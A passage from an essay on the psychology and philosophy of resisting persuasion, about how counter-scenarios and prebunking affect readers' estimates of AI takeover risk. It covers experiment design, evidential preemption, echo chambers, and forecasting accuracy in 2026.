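A simpler study would skip the two groups in the middle column and compare 28% with 20%. The 8-point difference would look like protection from the counter-scenario, although 4 of those points come from the counter-scenario's direct persuasion. *Enhancing misinformation correction* notes that many studies make this kind of comparison, between people who saw misinformation with a correction and people who saw only the misinformation, and that it is inadequate.

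Using a separate group to find the 16% also avoids asking people for an estimate between the two texts. That question might anchor them, as it may have in the Amazon experiment.

Resistance also depends on the scale. A move from 1% to 5% and a move from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but the first is a much bigger change of mind. Statisticians often deal with this by using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 28% is odds of about 0.39, so the narrative multiplied unprepared readers' odds by 1.56. Among prepared readers, going from 16% to 20% multiplied the odds by 1.31. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions:

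reduction = 1 − ln(1.31) ÷ ln(1.56) ≈ 38%.

On this log-odds scale, the counter-scenario prevented about 38% of the narrative's effect instead of 50%. Both scales show some resistance here, but they can give opposite results. If the counter-scenario had lowered estimates to 4% and the narrative had then raised them to 8%, the movement would still be 4 points. But the odds would have more than doubled, so on the log-odds scale the counter-scenario would have made readers easier to persuade. Researchers should choose the scale before they see any results.

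Researchers also need a plan for participants who answer 0%, because the log-odds of zero are infinitely negative. Even on the ordinary probability scale, a counter-scenario can't lower these participants' estimates any further. This problem is common. In the American election survey, for example, 60% of participants started at the end of the scale on one measure of fraud and had no room to improve.

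A single probability estimate would miss some of a story's effects. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, argue that researchers focus too much on whether people think misinformation is accurate and too little on whether it changes their attitudes and intentions. A reader could find *AI 2027* far-fetched and still want a treaty with China because of it. The experiment should therefore measure policy preferences as well as probability estimates, and resistance separately for each.

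### Designing the missing experiment

The four groups in the table above can show whether a counter-scenario protects people from a takeover narrative. They can't show whether a takeover narrative likewise protects people from a counter-scenario, or whether the protection comes from refuting arguments or just from telling the other story first. A fuller experiment would use these combinations.

| First text | Second text |
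|---|---|
| Neutral text | Neutral text, takeover narrative or counter-scenario |
| Counter-scenario | Neutral text or takeover narrative |
| Refutation of the narrative's arguments | Neutral text or takeover narrative |
| Refutation of other arguments for takeover | Neutral text or takeover narrative |
| Takeover narrative | Neutral text or counter-scenario |
| Refutation of the counter-scenario's arguments | Neutral text or counter-scenario |
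| Refutation of other arguments against takeover | Neutral text or counter-scenario |

This makes 15 groups. The refutations are true refutational defences, some answering the arguments that readers will meet in the second text and others answering only different ones. If inoculation occurs, the refutations should protect readers better than a story that answers no arguments. If anchoring explains the whole effect, a story that lowers estimates as much as a refutation does should keep them low equally well.

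All the texts should take about the same time to read. *AI 2027* would need an abridged version, because few paid participants will concentrate for an hour, and its authors should approve the cuts. Supporters and critics should also check the refutations of their own arguments, or the refutations of one side could be much stronger than those of the other.

Some participants should read the second text straight away and others a week later. McGuire expected protection against novel arguments to develop over a few days, while Chong and Druckman's results suggest that the first text will lose influence during the same period. Everyone should answer the questions immediately after the second text and again a week later. This would cover all four of Miller and Campbell's patterns without adding more groups.

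To test for irritation, the researchers could put a warning at the top of half the refutations, chosen at random. Before people read anything, the researchers should ask them how much they know about AI risk, because asking afterwards created uncertainty in the Harvard survey.

The main obstacle is the number of participants. Suppose the narrative raises unprepared readers' estimates by 0.2 standard deviations, and preparation halves that. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the narrative raises them by 5 points without preparation and 2.5 with it. The researchers are then looking for a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations between two effects, and each effect is itself a difference between two uncertain averages. With groups of equal size,

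people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 3,100.

The calculation includes a 4 because it combines four averages. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if preparation had no effect, the experiment would give a false positive one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at 80%. The four groups that define resistance therefore need about 12,500 people altogether. Testing whether the narrative persuades anyone at all would take about 800.

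The requirement depends heavily on how well preparation works.

| Share of the narrative's effect prevented | People in each group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 800 | 3,100 |
| Half | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 37%, as in the Dutch replication | 5,700 | 22,900 |

With 3,100 people per group, the 15 groups would need about 47,000, and testing two delays would double that. If a fifth of participants didn't return after a week, each group would have to start with about 3,900 to end with 3,100.

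Asking participants for an estimate at the start would reduce the sample size needed, because researchers could subtract much of the variation between people. If starting and final estimates had a correlation of 0.7, each group would need only about 1,600 participants. However, people might stick to their first number. Asking beforehand about related attitudes instead, such as general worry about technology, would reduce that risk but would require a larger sample.

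The researchers could also begin with the version most likely to work, in which people read a refutation of exactly the arguments they are about to meet. Testing this in both directions with one delay would take seven groups, or about 11,000 people under the starting estimate, roughly as many as in the experiment on politicians' statements about jobs. If neither refutation protected anyone, testing counter-scenarios that refute nothing would hardly be worth the money. If only one did, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different texts before concluding anything about the two sides, because one refutation might have been better written.

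## When resistance is good judgment and when it is entrenchment

Suppose someone ran the full experiment with 15 groups and found that a counter-scenario halves the effect of *AI 2027*. As with Owen, the nurse, that result alone wouldn't show whether the readers were better off. They might have become entrenched, meaning that they held their view more firmly in a way that also blocked good evidence against it. Psychologists can measure how much people resist, but whether people should resist depends on how much weight the evidence deserves, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s.

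### "My opponents will tell you"

*Evidential Preemption* (2021), by the philosopher Endre Begby, describes a common move in argument in which a speaker tells an audience what opponents will say, so that hearing it later no longer counts as evidence for the audience. Its basic form is "my opponents will tell you that *q*, but I say *p*". *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015 the television host Bill O'Reilly said that wages had fallen under President Obama, that Obama would blame the recession he inherited, and that the real causes were automation and the cost of doing business. O'Reilly offered no argument against the recession explanation, but he prepared his viewers to hear it.

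Unlike inoculation, evidential preemption therefore needs no refutation. A columnist might write, "Fans of *AI 2027* will show you a graph, but it's all hype." This preempts the graph without saying what is wrong with it. A fan does the same by writing, "Sceptics will tell you nothing terrible has happened yet, but they're in denial."

Begby thinks it can be rational to keep believing a claim when you meet counterevidence that the speaker warned you about. If you trust someone's claim, you are also trusting them to have weighed the evidence properly. So if they already know about the counterevidence and still believe the claim, it shouldn't trouble you much. Begby calls the abusive version "epistemic grooming", but he also sees an honest use in guiding people who can't work through complicated evidence alone. For example, a doctor might warn a patient that a screening test often gives false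 alarms.

Butzer objects that the warning is itself evidence against the speaker. If you ask a stranger the time and she replies, "Other people may tell you it's 4 PM, but I say it's 2 PM," you should trust her less than if she had just said 2 PM. Likewise, a law professor who says that other law professors disagree with her about a court ruling has told you that the experts are divided, so you should immediately become less confident. The preemption only makes you count the disagreement earlier, so you don't need to adjust again when you later meet one of the professors who disagrees.

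In Begby's best case, you know that Smith is reliable, you know nothing about Jones, and Smith warns you about Jones. Butzer replies that even here Jones's disagreement should count at least a little. That seems right, but the AI debate is mostly unlike this case. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who took opposite sides in the Toronto debate, shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. A warning from either about the other is much closer to the law professor's warning.

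If Butzer is right, reading an honest inoculation should weaken people's belief slightly, because they learn that informed people disagree. The students in McGuire's experiment and the Dutch replication did rate their beliefs slightly lower after reading a refutation, though this could have been chance.

Butzer also discusses an objection by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who holds that what it is reasonable to believe depends on your total evidence, not the order in which you got it. On that principle, two groups that start with the same estimate and read the same two AI stories in opposite orders should end with the same estimate. If they don't, at least one group has reasoned badly, though we wouldn't know which from the difference alone. Begby has a hunch that the principle fails when some of the evidence is about how reliable the rest is, and warnings are evidence of that kind.

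### The same warning, true and false

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on whether a warning is true. Nadia, an invented pharmacist, gives AI takeover a 10% chance. She thinks a persuasive takeover story is three times likelier to appear if the danger is real, say 60% against 20%. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real.

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1 to 3, so Nadia should raise her estimate to 25% after reading a persuasive takeover story.

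Now suppose a friend tells Nadia beforehand that people write such stories whether or not the danger is real, because the stories sell. If the friend is right, the story is equally likely either way, so the multiplier is 1 and Nadia is right to resist the story completely and stay at 10%. If the friend is wrong but she believes him, she also stays at 10%, even though her evidence supports 25%. An experiment would record the same resistance in both cases.

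The same calculation applies to a critic's story. If a persuasive critique is three times as likely to appear when the danger *isn't* real as when it is, reading one should divide Nadia's odds by 3, which makes them 1 to 27, or a probability of about 3.6%. A friend who warns her that somebody always writes a reassuring reply can protect her from an error or lead her into one.

| What Nadia hears first | Estimate after a takeover story | Estimate after a critic's story |
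|---|---|---|
| No warning | 25% | 3.6% |
| A true warning, which she believes | 10% | 10% |
| A false warning, which she believes | 10% (should be 25%) | 10% (should be 3.6%) |
| A warning she thinks is 50% likely to be true | 14% | 7% |

In the last row, Nadia thinks a takeover story has a 60% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't (halfway between 20% and 60%), so the multiplier is 1.5. Someone who only half trusts a warning should only partly discount the story.

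Even a true warning gives Nadia reason to discount only the *existence* of a persuasive story, not the arguments in it. If *AI 2027* argues that slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop AI from speeding up research inside one company, she can check that reasoning herself, regardless of why it was written.

If Nadia treats a story's appearance as evidence, she should treat its absence as evidence too. If its appearance should raise her estimate to 25%, its absence should have lowered it to about 5%. Weighted by how likely each possibility is, the two estimates average out to the 10% she started with. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, then, nobody can reasonably expect to become more worried in both cases, or less worried in both. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, agrees that these assumptions make predictable polarisation irrational, but he rejects them.

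### Ignoring evidence because you already know

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke presented a puzzle in a lecture at Cambridge, which Gilbert Harman later made widely known. If I know that something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and I should ignore evidence I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can ignore all future evidence against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a case in which I know my car is in the parking lot. Doug, a reliable colleague, says he saw a car just like mine being towed. I conclude that his report is misleading, since my car is in the lot. When the towing company phones, I dismiss that too. Then I walk to the lot and can't find my car, and by the same reasoning I should dismiss what I see.

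Harman answers that new evidence can change what I know. I may have known this morning that my car was in the lot, but after Doug's report I may no longer know it. In that case, the statement "if I know this, the evidence against it is misleading" is still true, but I can't use it to dismiss what he said.

Kripke noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could get round this by avoiding the evidence. Here, that could mean never opening *AI 2027*. One reply draws on the mathematician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that gathering evidence is the best policy on average if it takes almost no time or effort. *AI 2027* takes an hour to read, so a busy person can reasonably skip it, but they can't then count its argument as answered.

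People are sometimes right to dismiss evidence in advance. The encyclopedia describes an auditor who expects a biased list of facts and ignores it when it comes, based on evidence about its source rather than confidence that the accounts are sound. When Nadia's friend was right, he gave her the same kind of reason. In any case, a reader who assigns takeover a probability of 10% or 60% doesn't claim to *know* what will happen, so they can't use Kripke's argument, which starts from such a claim.

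### When disagreement makes people more certain

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. A bubble is a group whose members don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Members of an echo chamber do hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but it may make things worse in an echo chamber.

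Nguyen's example is a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that these outsiders will call the group a cult. When they do, members keep their beliefs because they expected the accusation, and they may trust the leader more for having predicted it. Something like this happened with Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant hid a child sex trafficking ring. A believer went in with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of his online forum decided that he was a paid actor.

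The extra trust in the leader is a mistake, by the same arithmetic as before. Outsiders would deny the ghosts whether or not there were any, so predicting their denial took no special knowledge. Arguments about AI are full of predictions that are just as easy to make. People who warn that sceptics will call them doomers will be right, and so will people who warn that AI companies will talk up their products.

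Distrust of outsiders isn't always a mistake, though. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people around them were corrupt and untrustworthy. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that everyone has to decide whose judgment to rely on, and that it makes sense to start with people who seem to get important things right. If another group keeps getting them wrong, its support for a new idea becomes a reason to doubt the idea. Hales (2025), in *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, and Levy, in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, also argue that rational people can end up in echo chambers.

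Two opposed groups can both follow this policy and both become nearly certain they are right. It works only for the group that began with mostly true beliefs, and neither group can tell from its own perspective which one that is. Someone deciding whether to trust *AI 2027* or its critics would do better to check how accurate each has been on questions that events have already settled than to count how often each shares their views on unsettled ones.

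People who disagree at this level may also need a different kind of conversation. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia studied 3,051 debates on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. People changed their minds more often in debates with concessions and empathy, and less often in debates with direct challenges and deflection. These are only correlations, and people may find it easier to be gracious to someone who is already wavering. But they fit Freeborn's argument that people who interpret evidence through different background assumptions have to find some common ground in those assumptions before more evidence will help.

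### Is prebunking manipulation?

Critics of prebunking say it does to people what the cult leader does. Salvo, a polemical magazine, objects to guidance that tells journalists to warn their audience about manipulators before repeating a myth, and calls the guidance itself emotional manipulation. A more careful version of the charge has three premises:

1. Prebunking reaches people before they can judge the claim for themselves.
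2. It shows them a weakened version of the opposing case.
3. The prebunker decides what they should learn to resist.

If all three are true, people may come to reject a view that they never had a fair chance to consider.

The usual answer to the first premise, and the one van der Linden relies on, is that false claims keep influencing people even after a correction. This assumes that somebody knows which claims are false. When nobody does, each side has the same reason to try to reach readers first, and readers gain nothing from the competition. The evidence on timing is also less favourable to prebunking than this answer requires.

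The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) offers a better reply by distinguishing blocking misinformation from prompting people to think harder about it. Blocking takes a decision away from people, whereas prompting leaves it with them and makes them better at deciding. This reply doesn't depend on who is right. Readers who think harder can still be persuaded by a counter-scenario that gives checkable reasons for doubting *AI 2027*, but are less likely to be persuaded by one that only sneers at its authors or their motives.

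A field study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), gives the reply some support. Van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain. In a quiz that 806 people answered, those who had been shown the video were 21 percentage points better at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the benefit lasted five months. They were also more likely to click on a link to learn more. This counts against the idea that prebunking stops people thinking, though people who want to learn more about manipulation may still be unwilling to hear the other side.

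The second premise is largely true. In Context's *Prebunking*, the researchers behind the five technique videos themselves describe giving people a "weakened dose" of misinformation. Seeing a weakened version of a scam does people little harm, but a weakened version of a serious argument is a straw man. When either side may be right, readers can lose something important by seeing the straw man first. The only good remedy is to let the other side approve the summary of its argument.

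Roozenbeek, van der Linden, Lewandowsky and their colleagues can answer the third premise by saying that their videos teach viewers to recognize manipulation techniques and leave them to decide what is true. This reply is strong for false dichotomies, which are bad arguments whoever makes them. It is weaker for emotional language, because warning viewers about it would count mostly against takeover narratives. People from both sides would therefore have to choose which techniques to teach in videos about rival AI futures.

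Defenders of manipulation sometimes argue that the other side manipulates people too. LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* accepts that this must make some difference, but finds it hard to say what difference, or why. Doctors once concealed bad news from patients for their own good, and modern medical ethics rejects this because patients should be free from other people's control. Both sides of the AI argument could claim to be answering the other's manipulation, so this defence would excuse both.

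A more serious defence of prebunking is based on democratic legitimacy. McKenna's *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy* discusses a tension that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson identified. Good policy should follow the scientific evidence, but it is legitimate only if the public broadly accepts it, so someone may have to persuade people. This is a real reason to prebunk on climate change, but it does not apply to AI takeover because there is no scientific agreement for the public to accept.

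Someone who doesn't know which side is right can still write an inoculation honestly if they say which side they are on, give reasons that readers can check, and describe the rival story in a way its supporters accept. But they can't justify it by saying that readers needed protection from a falsehood.

### Considering the opposite

Other methods try to make people more accurate without choosing a side for them. The best known comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). According to Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017), the experiment compared two theories of bias. One is that people reason badly because they want to reach a particular conclusion, so they need a reason to be fair. The other is that they already want the truth but fail to ask the right questions, so they need a better method.

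Lord and colleagues used a task from an earlier experiment, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better, and both became more extreme. This time the researchers told some participants to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, and told others to ask themselves at every step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

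Telling people to be fair made little difference, and they still favoured the study they agreed with. People who considered the opposite rated the two studies much more evenly, and their views didn't become more extreme. A second experiment, in which people tested an impression of someone's personality, gave a similar result. Materials that simply made the opposite possibility more noticeable also helped.

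The method can also weaken anchoring, one of the reasons the first AI story might have more influence than the second. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's figure. The figure influenced them less if they first listed reasons it might be wrong.

For someone reading about AI, the question would be something like "Would I find this graph convincing if it showed progress slowing down?" A worried reader and a sceptic can both ask it without knowing who is right. That is its main advantage over inoculation, which gives people answers to only one side's arguments. Its main limitation is that it was designed to reduce bias, which doesn't always make people more accurate. Asking the question may lead a reader to abandon a correct first impression.

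The two approaches may also work better together. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 7,286 people. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. A counter-scenario could end with such a prompt by asking readers what evidence would make *AI 2027* more likely than the story they have just read.

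### Two readers in 2026

The events of 2026 make a good test, because they gave trouble to people on both sides.

A reader who met a counter-scenario in 2025 might have learned three replies to fast timelines: progress is about to stall, benchmarks consist of tidy software tasks, and people in the industry always say that AGI is close. In November 2026 this reader sees *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

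A reader with good judgment drops the first reply because progress didn't stall. The second reply partly holds because METR's tasks are still mostly software, though METR also reports improvement on work that is hard to score. A reader who uses the second reply to keep believing the first is entrenched.

Two articles from the same month can be used to test the third reply. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. This claim is weaker evidence when it comes from people who have made it every year than when it comes from someone who has abandoned a slower forecast, because that person would have been much less likely to make it if nothing had changed. Todd falls somewhere between these two cases. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.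 Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he says that the progress he predicted was too slow. His revision is weaker evidence than a reversal would be, because he already leaned towards expecting fast progress.

How far should the reader move? Suppose they gave fast progress a 20% chance in 2025, and think METR's results are four times likelier if fast progress is under way. Their odds go from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1, or 50%. But suppose they also think takeover has a 20% chance if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. Then their estimate of takeover goes from 8% to only 12.5%:

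before: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

after: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

A sceptic can admit to having been badly wrong about how fast AI would progress and still think that takeover is unlikely. A sceptic who won't admit the mistake, for fear of having to concede everything else, is protecting their view of takeover from evidence that barely weakens it.

The other reader started with *AI 2027* and learned to expect critics to underestimate AI. Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts mostly supports this. Superforecasters and the public predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI researchers predicted somewhat slower progress. But the heads of AI companies predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

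Older forecasts did much worse. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985. That same year I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about evidence, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine before 2000.

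A good judge doesn't dismiss this as "late, but coming", since no date could count against that claim. Lateness also matters because the plot of *AI 2027* depends on a Chinese rival two months behind and a committee with no time to think. If each step takes three times as long, governments and defenders have longer to react. The reader should therefore lower their estimate somewhat, and decide now what would lower it further. For example, if Diego Basch wins his bet that no superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028, that should count against the story's speed.

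But a good judge doesn't treat the archive of failed AI forecasts as a refutation of new ones either. The archive includes only failures, so it can't show how often AI forecasts fail, and any subject with enough forecasters would produce a similar list. Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion, though it happened 29 years later than they forecast.

### Telling the two apart

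One way to tell judgment from entrenchment is to ask people to state the rival case so well that its supporters accept it as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, in which judges have to guess which statements came from real believers. A reader who thinks *AI 2027* is about computers that become conscious and hostile would fail. But passing doesn't show that someone's resistance is good judgment. Begby thinks that people at the political extremes usually know the other side's arguments quite well and don't find them persuasive, and the experts the Forecasting Research Institute brought together could summarise each other's views without coming to share them.

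A harder test is whether strong arguments still persuade people. Suppose that before people read a counter-scenario, a strong argument would raise their estimate of the probability of AI takeover by 8 percentage points, and a weak one would raise it by 4. If the increases are 7 and 1 after they read it, they have learned to discount weak arguments, but if both increases are 1, they have become entrenched.

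People judge arguments by their conclusions. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, searched harder for objections and rated the arguments weaker. Researchers could test for this bias by putting the same flaw into two arguments, one for each side. For example, one might predict explosive progress from two good months, and the other a lasting plateau from two bad ones. A reader with good judgment notices the flaw in both, while an entrenched reader notices it only in the argument they dislike.

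Scored forecasts are the most objective test, because nobody has to agree about what makes an argument strong, but they can mislead if all the questions depend on the same thing. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance to each of ten predictions, all about how fast AI will improve. If progress is fast, all ten may come true, for an excellent average score of 0.04. If it is slow, all ten may fail, for a terrible 0.64. Either way, the reader has in effect made one guess, which is weak evidence of how well they judge takeover. A better set would also ask how quickly hospitals adopt AI, whether governments sign a treaty, and how often new models disobey instructions in safety tests, since a person could easily be right about one of these and wrong about the others.
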